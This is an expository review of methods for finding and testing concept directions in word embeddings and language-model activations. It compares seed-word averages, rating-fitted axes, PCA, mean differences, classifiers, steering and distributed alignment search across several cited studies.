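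The same dependence affects tests of edited embeddings. After Hard Debiasing, the correlation between gender beliefs and the gender direction was 0.05 for Bolukbasi and colleagues' occupations but 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's identities. Joseph and Morgan treat the remaining correlation as a weakness of the edit, but some should remain because their identities include "mother", "son" and other family words, which Hard Debiasing leaves gendered on purpose.

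The embeddings were most reliable for extreme beliefs. With the best settings for each dimension, they put 74.9% of clearly different pairs of identities in the right order, and almost all pairs involving the most extreme identities. For example, they perfectly ranked "thug" and "criminal" for how strongly people associate them with Black Americans, but not "liberal".

### Fitting a direction to ratings

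If we want a direction that matches human ratings, we could use some of those ratings to find it. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) tested this on ratings of properties such as the size of animals and the cost of clothes.

The ratings come from a project first described in *Semantic projection* (2018), which used averages of seed words. For size, it subtracted the average of "small", "little" and "tiny" from the average of "large", "big" and "huge". Across 52 combinations of category and property, the median correlation with the ratings was 0.47. It fell to 0.18 with only the "large" end of each scale, and to zero with only the "small" end. The subtraction matters because it removes what the two ends have in common.

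Erk and Apidianaki compared this kind of seed direction with a direction f fitted to the ratings. If word i has vector w_i and rating y_i, the fitted direction minimises

Σ_i (w_i·f − c y_i − b)²

where c and b allow for the different scales of ratings and vectors. A third version combined the two sources. It treated the seed words as extra rated words with extreme ratings, and it penalised f for turning away from the seed direction.

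They trained on four fifths of the words in each category and tested on the rest. The score is the share of word pairs in the right order, counting pairs of two test words and pairs of a test word with a training word:

| Vectors | Seed words only | Ratings only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Directions fitted to the ratings alone did little better than guessing, and worse than ranking the words by frequency, which scored 0.58. Erk and Apidianaki suspected overfitting, because most categories have only about 50 words and the GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions. When they scrambled the ratings, the method still fitted them perfectly.

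The combined method's lead is partly due to the scoring. A method could reproduce the training ratings and put every test word exactly in the middle, without any information about the test words. It would still correctly order 75% of the mixed pairs, those with one training word and one test word, because a word in the middle is on the right side of most others. With 40 training words and 10 test words, nearly all the scored pairs are mixed, so this method would score about 0.72. A seed direction doesn't have this advantage because it is computed without the ratings.

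Neu, Dillon and Erk, in *Rating-based property axes*, give scores both ways for the same ratings, using a different set of GloVe vectors:

| Direction | Pairs of new words | Mixed pairs included |
|---|---|---|
| Seed words only | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Seed words and ratings combined | 0.701 | 0.779 |
| Ratings only, fitted to the order | 0.703 | 0.797 |

On new words alone, adding ratings improves the score by about 0.07. This is half the gain in the other column but still useful.

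The last row is a new method that needs no seed words. For any two training words a and b, where people rated b higher, it adds a penalty of

max(0, d − (w_b·f − w_a·f))

which is zero once b lies at least d further along f than a. This is the penalty a support vector machine uses, applied to differences between words, so the method is closely related to a classifier. It did as well as the combined method, which suggests that the ratings contained enough information all along and that the first way of fitting them was at fault.

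A larger test by Neu and colleagues supports this. It used 1,200 nouns that people had rated for aspects of animacy, such as the ability to think or to move. On new nouns, the order-based directions had an average correlation of 0.789 with the ratings, while minimising squared errors without seed words gave 0.05. With about 960 training nouns, overfitting is unlikely to explain such a low figure, so the optimisation probably went wrong. Minimising squared errors can work well with a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026), ridge regression on 2,859 concepts predicted held-out ratings with an average rank correlation of 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision.

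How much the ratings help depends on the property. These are some of Erk and Apidianaki's results for GloVe, with mixed pairs included:

| Words and property | Seed words only | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| US states, cost | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Clothing, cost | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Clothing, wealth | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Clothing, gender | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Professions, gender | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| First names, gender | 0.87 | 0.87 |

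Seed words alone were enough for gender but failed completely for cost. The scoring exaggerates the gains in the top rows, because a method with no information about the new words could score about 0.72. This exaggeration does not affect the contrast between gender and cost in the first column. Ratings also did not improve the ranking of GloVe vectors by formality or complexity, where the seed directions already scored 0.73 and 0.74.

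These tests can't show whether a fitted direction works outside the category it was fitted to, because the training and test words come from the same category. A direction fitted to animals may capture what distinguishes large animals from small ones rather than size in general. When Neu and colleagues applied their noun directions to verbs, the best one had a correlation of only 0.286 with people's ratings of how intentional the verbs' actions were, although people had answered a slightly different question about the nouns.

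### Where PCA fits in

Joseph and Morgan compared paired PCA with averages, and Neu and colleagues compared averages with fitted directions. Together, their results suggest that paired PCA and averages agree with human judgements about equally well and that fitted directions agree somewhat better, but a proper test would compare all three methods on the same words and ratings.

*Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) comes close to answering this question, but it compares only word lists and doesn't show which axis predicts new ratings better. It compares principal components with axes fitted to ratings by partial least squares. This method looks for directions that have a high covariance with the ratings, and is the counterpart of the mean difference for graded labels. The paper claims a clear difference only for the third axis, where the most extreme words differ from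 those PCA finds. The first axes partly coincide, as we would expect when the words were chosen to range from unpleasant to pleasant.

Studies of language models mostly use averages too. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), directions from pairs of antonyms correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with human ratings of 301 words on 28 properties. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to 360 words and 32 scales. It uses PCA only to summarise the scales after antonym pairs have defined them.

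### Whose judgements count

A survey average can also be a poor standard. If half of the respondents rate golf at 80 on a class scale and half at 20, a direction that puts golf at 50 matches the average but no respondent's rating. In Kozlowski and colleagues' survey, the standard deviation of a word's ratings averaged 23.1 points for race and class and 20.8 for gender, so people disagreed a good deal about all three. Collins (2019) found general agreement on cultural meanings in the United States, but also some signs that people's race and class affect their answers.

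The wording of the question put to raters also matters. Linguists have long suspected that a verb's grammar depends partly on whether its subject acts or undergoes something, as in "play" and "freeze". A 2024 study found that human ratings of this property predicted the verbs' grammar poorly. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (Neu, Dillon and Erk, 2025) found the expected link using directions from seed words. The raters in the earlier study had been asked about intention, and that question may have been too narrow. When people find a property hard to rate, a direction that disagrees with their ratings could be the better measure.

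A high correlation for gender is therefore weak evidence for using the same method on another concept. Class directions can fail on occupations even when they work on sports. Nationality is even less certain, because none of these surveys tests a nationality direction. Joseph and Morgan used ratings of national identities, but those were about personality traits. Kozlowski and colleagues measured race only as a contrast between Black and white, though they acknowledged that race has several dimensions. Anyone who wants to measure class or nationality should first collect ratings for a sample of the words they will study.

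## Which direction a trained network uses

A direction can match people's ratings even if no program uses it. A table of word vectors produces no output, so we can't tell from the table alone whether a program uses the direction. To find out, we have to feed the vectors to another program and see what changes, as Dev and colleagues did with their inference model.

We can test a direction more directly inside a neural network. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and a series of layers then computes new lists, called activations, each layer working from the previous one's output. If we change an activation, the later layers work with the changed version. So if we think a direction represents a person's year of birth, we can move an activation along it and check whether the model names a different year.

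Researchers often train a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts a concept from the activations, and do no further tests. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the later layers may not use it.

### Steering and swapping

Steering adds a multiple of a unit direction v to the activation a while the model is running:

a' = a + αv

If v represents formality, a larger α should make the text more formal, until the change is so large that the text breaks down.

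An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. It gives the base activation the source's position along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone:

a' = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

Suppose the base is about someone born in the 1920s and the source is about someone born in the 1980s. If v is the direction the model uses for birth year, the model should now place the first person's birth in the 1980s. The new position along v comes from a real input, so the change has a natural size.

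*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns the direction from such swaps. DAS starts with a random direction, performs many swaps, and uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until the outputs are as close as possible to what the source's value requires. For several concepts or dimensions, it learns a change of coordinates for the whole activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that each concept gets its own group of coordinates, and a last group holds activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

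A swap can succeed even if the network doesn't represent the concept as a single unit. In the original DAS experiments, swapping one subspace worked perfectly for the concept of whether one word implies another, but that subspace turned out to consist of smaller representations of the individual words.

A direction can predict a concept perfectly and still have no effect on a network's output. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates and that the later layers use only the first. The activation is (3, 0.01) or (1, 0.01) when the concept is present, and (−1, −0.01) or (−3, −0.01) when it is absent. Least-squares regression on labels of +1 and −1 gives the weights (0, 100), because the second coordinate fits the labels exactly. But swapping the second coordinate between two inputs changes the activation by at most 0.02 and doesn't change the output. The mean difference is (4, 0.02), which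 points almost exactly along the first coordinate. A ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.1 brings the regression direction to within about 3 degrees of that coordinate.

We can also expect the mean difference to steer well because adding it in full to one group's activations moves their average onto the other group's average. If the later layers respond linearly, the average output also moves to that of the other group, whichever coordinates those layers use. A step along a classifier direction has the right effect only to the extent that the later layers respond to that direction.

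This argument doesn't apply to swaps. In the earlier eight-word example, "king" and "woman" have the same position along the mean difference, so swapping their positions changes nothing. If the later layers compute r·a for some vector r, only a swap along r always reproduces the source's output. DAS therefore looks for the direction the later layers use, which could differ from both the mean difference and a classifier's direction.

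### True and false statements

Early work on steering language models often used PCA. *Representation Engineering* mainly applied PCA to the differences in activations between pairs of prompts, and found that this could work better when the prompts in a pair differed only in the concept. For behaviours rather than concepts, it reversed the sign of every second difference, which largely avoids the centring error.

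Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the mean difference with logistic regression in LLaMA-2 models. They first looked for the activations that affect how a model judges a statement such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They ran the model on this false statement and on a true one about Toronto, copied activations from the second run into the first, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement, including those at the final punctuation mark.

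The first two principal components of the activations at the punctuation mark separated true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark had chosen statements that differed in little else, which suits pooled PCA. When they used the activations at the last word instead, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, putting those ending in "China" together whether or not they were true.

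They then computed truth directions from statements about cities or numbers and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. For false statements, the effect is

effect = (D' − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and D' is its value for false statements after the change. An effect of 0 means that nothing happened, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does genuine ones. The table shows the effects on false and true statements, in that order:

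| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Mean difference | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.61, 0.96 |
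| "Larger than" | Mean difference | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean difference | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

The methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but by Marks and Tegmark's count the mean difference had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. Its advantage was large in the 13B model and much smaller in the 70B model, where logistic regression trained on cities was better at making the model label true statements as false.

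Part of the mean difference's lead may come from step size. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would move the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. For a classifier at angle θ to the mean difference Δ, this gives a step of length ‖Δ‖ cos θ, which is half the length of Δ when θ is 60 degrees. A longer step along the classifier direction might have had more effect.

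The last two rows show that an intervention can move the answer towards "TRUE" without this being enough to establish that the direction represents truth. Those directions came from text that has nothing to do with facts and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. They were poor at recognising truth on many datasets, yet the mean difference had a strong effect on false statements. A likely reason is that the true statements about Spanish words also tended to be more probable, with a correlation of 0.95.

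### Detection and steering in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many methods on 500 concepts in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 144 examples for each concept. Half were responses that included the concept, written by another language model. The other half were Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions.

They scored detection and steering separately. For detection, they used each direction to rank new passages by whether the concept was present, and scored the ranking by AUC. Some of the passages used a related word in a different sense.

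For steering, they added the direction to the activations while the model answered instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so an answer that fails completely on one of them scores zero. They tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. These are the averages over the four layers:

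| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | – | 0.894 |

The mean difference and logistic regression were equally good detectors, except in the later layer of the larger model, where logistic regression was ahead at 0.942 against 0.921. In steering, the mean difference scored more than twice as high as logistic regression, which did slightly worse than either form of PCA. This is clear evidence that we can't use detection scores to choose which direction to steer with.

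The size of the steps could also matter. Wu and colleagues set each step to a multiple of the largest activation along the direction in the detection data. If activations vary little along a classifier direction, its steps would therefore be small, and the 14 strengths may not fully make up for this.

The PCA results are weak evidence about paired PCA, because the examples had no natural pairs: the two halves of the set were written in response to different instructions. One version of PCA used only examples with the concept and subtracted their mean, so it found an axis along which those examples differed from one another. The other version took differences between random pairs from the whole set. These differences have twice the covariance of the pooled data, so this version is the same as pooled PCA except that it scales each difference to length one.

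The mean difference was also far from the best single direction available. Like the mean difference, ReFT-r1 steers by adding one fixed direction, but Wu and colleagues trained that direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the responses that contained it. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, still well below the score from simply requesting the concept in the prompt.

Directions can also come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn, without labels, to break activations down into a large set of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. They scored 0.165 for steering in AxBench, where LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, scored 0.615. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA when a supervised method is used to select and label the directions. A poor steering score can therefore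 reflect how researchers picked a direction from the set, as well as how they learned the set.

### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues compared regression directions with DAS itself. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and took the activation at the last part of the name in layer 8, where interventions worked best. The model's next digit gives the decade, so they could swap positions between two people and measure how far the predicted decade was from the source's true one. They set the variance of the birth years to 1, so the prediction error below is the share of the variation that a direction fails to explain:

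| Direction | Prediction error | Error after swap | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

Regression without a penalty predicted birth years best, but swapping along its direction barely changed the output. The error was 13.7, the same as when the activations were left unchanged. The ridge direction and DAS roughly halved this error. Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so an angle of 26.3 degrees is very small.

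The direction DAS finds has the most effect on the answer, but it explains only 31% of the variation in birth years, compared with 93% for regression without a penalty.

Emneby and colleagues trained each ridge direction only to predict birth years, but they chose the penalty by its effect on swaps. They had about a dozen penalties to try, so this choice alone could hardly have produced a direction so close to the DAS direction unless one of the candidates already pointed that way.

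As the penalty increased, the ridge direction first turned towards the DAS direction and then away from it. A very large penalty gives the counterpart of the mean difference for a graded concept, so the best direction in this experiment lay between that counterpart and the direction without a penalty. Pooled PCA would have been a bad choice because the best ridge direction put little weight on the first principal component, which had a variance of 25,570.

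Testing on new people would have shown that the regression without a penalty overfits. When Emneby and colleagues trained it on 80% of the people, its error was 0.05 on those people and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge direction's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

Their second experiment used a small four-layer transformer that other researchers had trained to predict sequences of symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor must track how likely each state is, so the correct output after any intervention can be calculated exactly. Regression without a penalty predicted these probabilities with an error of 0.000095, against 0.0040 for ridge regression, but its error after intervention was 0.21, against 0.0020. Its subspace was 89.8 degrees from that of DAS, while the ridge subspace was 28.9 degrees away. Testing predictions on new data did not reveal the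 problem, because on sequences left out of training, regression without a penalty still predicted about ten times better than ridge regression, even though intervening on its subspace still had no effect.

The reason is the same as in the example with two numbers. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ received 91.5% of the squared weight. In Llama the weight was spread over many directions that each had little effect, but a combination of them could still have mattered. Emneby and colleagues therefore ran DAS on only the 100 directions with the most weight, which held 34.8% of the total, and found no combination that changed the output.

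They acknowledge that their theory explains why regression without a penalty can fail but doesn't guarantee that adding a penalty leads to the direction the network uses. Even the best directions left about half of the original error in Llama, the only language model they tested. The theory covers regression on graded quantities, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers for two groups.

### Birds on land and water

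*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tests the whole range from classifier to PCA. It trains a classifier not to use a direction and measures whether the classifier stops depending on the concept, rather than testing which direction a network already uses.

The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird is on a land background and every waterbird is on water, so a classifier can label them all correctly using only the background. The test images show both types of bird on both backgrounds. The score is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, such as waterbirds on land.

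The researchers trained a classifier on activations from DINOv2, an image model, with a penalty for relying on a background direction v. For a linear classifier with weights w, the penalty is proportional to (w·v)², so it pushes w towards a right angle with v. If changing the background shifts the activations by Δ, the classifier's score changes by w·Δ. The penalty removes this effect if v points along Δ. If v detects the background well but doesn't point along Δ, w can be at right angles to v and still respond to Δ. In the example with two numbers, the classifier could still use the first number if the penalty applied only to the second.

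They varied v along the continuum-regression scale, where γ = 0 gives Fisher's discriminant, γ = 1 gives the mean difference and large values approach PCA. Fisher's discriminant did worst, with about 61% accuracy for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, below even the direction from logistic regression. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased from 0, stayed level between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell as v turned further towards the first principal component.

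The nonlinear classifier scored about 1.5 points higher near γ = 1.5 than at the mean difference, while the linear one did not improve. With 128 test images in each of the four combinations, 1.5 points is about two images, so the improvement could be chance. Fisher's discriminant scored much too low for chance to explain the difference.

The test favours the mean difference somewhat, because it changes the background and the mean difference measures the average effect of such a change. But that effect is also what we want to control when we edit a concept. The flat stretch beyond γ = 1 suggests that the direction doesn't need to match the mean difference exactly. In Llama, the best direction was on the classifier's side of the mean difference, so no single value was best in both experiments.

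### Other comparisons from 2026

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones in four language models. They used it to pick the correct program out of four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The mean difference generally did better than PCA on both collections of programming tasks. With one set of choices for the harder collection, switching from PCA to the mean difference raised Qwen's accuracy from 65.7% to 77.4%.

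This result is good evidence against centring the pair differences but weak evidence against paired PCA, because Ribeiro and colleagues subtracted the mean of the differences before running PCA, which repeats the centring error. PCA could still do well after this subtraction if correct and incorrect programs differed by more in some pairs than in others along the same line. They also measured only how well the directions ranked programs and did not intervene on the models.

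In the harder collection, the examples mattered more than the method. The source of the programs used to find the direction accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy, while all the choices about how to construct it accounted for 16%. In the easier collection, the figures were 18% and 42%. When the researchers made incorrect programs by adding a single bug to correct ones, the mean difference separated new pairs of this kind 83.3% of the time, but it picked the correct program from the harder collection's own candidates only 19.6% of the time. Closely matched pairs can evidently isolate a narrower concept than the one we want.

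In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for steering with classifiers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, such as one to answer in a structured data format and another to answer in plain text. The model usually followed the user. They then looked for a direction that predicts which instruction the model will follow.

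Fisher's discriminant predicted this with 97% accuracy, logistic regression with 92% and the mean difference with 81%. The mean difference barely improved on a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions, which reached 80%. The three directions had little in common, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.02 between the mean difference and Fisher's discriminant, 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression.

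For steering, they trained a logistic regression on each of four kinds of conflict. Adding the average of the four resulting directions raised the share of coherent answers that followed the developer from 13.2% to 53.0%. At a lower strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the individual directions reached between 11% and 26%. Fisher's discriminant, the best detector, reached only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

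So classifier directions can steer a model, at least after averaging, which probably cancels what is specific to each kind of conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain mean difference, so we can't tell whether it would have worked better or worse. They also tested only one model and four conflicts, and the intervention had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations.

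The mean difference can also fail as a steering direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used it to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about behaviour and personality. The effect varied from one question to the next and was unreliable for many of the behaviours. Steering was more reliable under two conditions that researchers can check beforehand: the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and the two groups were well separated along the mean difference.

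Braun also computed steering directions from seven types of prompt. The directions for the same behaviour differed, yet they worked about equally well. This makes it doubtful that a network always has one direction per concept for the right method to find.

Further training can also change the direction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a version further trained by reinforcement learning. In the original model, the mean difference and a classifier direction both separated reasoning problems from factual questions with an AUC of 1.00. After the extra training, a new classifier still separated them perfectly, but the mean difference had a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the original, and the classifier direction had rotated just as much. Vocabulary alone gave an AUC of 0.99, so the task was too easy to show which method detects better. Nabi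 also did not test how either direction affects the output.

### How far this applies to word vectors

With word vectors too, a classifier may detect a concept using a coordinate that a program taking the vectors as input ignores. Good accuracy on new words is therefore not enough reason to choose a direction for editing.

The size of the problem is probably different in word embeddings. In Llama, the first principal component had thousands of times the variance of the direction that mattered for birth years. Word vectors don't usually have such unequal scales, so a classifier's bias toward low-variance coordinates should do less harm. But Emneby and colleagues had about twice as many examples as dimensions, whereas a classifier direction fitted to 20 seed words in 300 dimensions is much less certain to begin with.

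Most of these experiments also concern concepts such as truth or birth year, which depend on a whole sentence or on facts about a person. None compares the methods on the gender, nationality or occupation of single words.

A version of the test is possible for skip-gram if we keep both of its vectors for every word. According to its formula, the model's preference for "she" over "he" as a neighbour of "nurse" is

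log( p(she | nurse) / p(he | nurse) ) = (u_she − u_he) · v_nurse

Adding t times a unit direction g to the vector for "nurse" changes this by t(u_she − u_he)·g. The change is therefore largest when g points along the difference between the context vectors of "she" and "he", which may not be parallel to the difference between their word vectors. With a longer list of neighbours, we could compare how much each candidate direction changes the words the model predicts around "nurse", and how much it changes predictions unrelated to gender.
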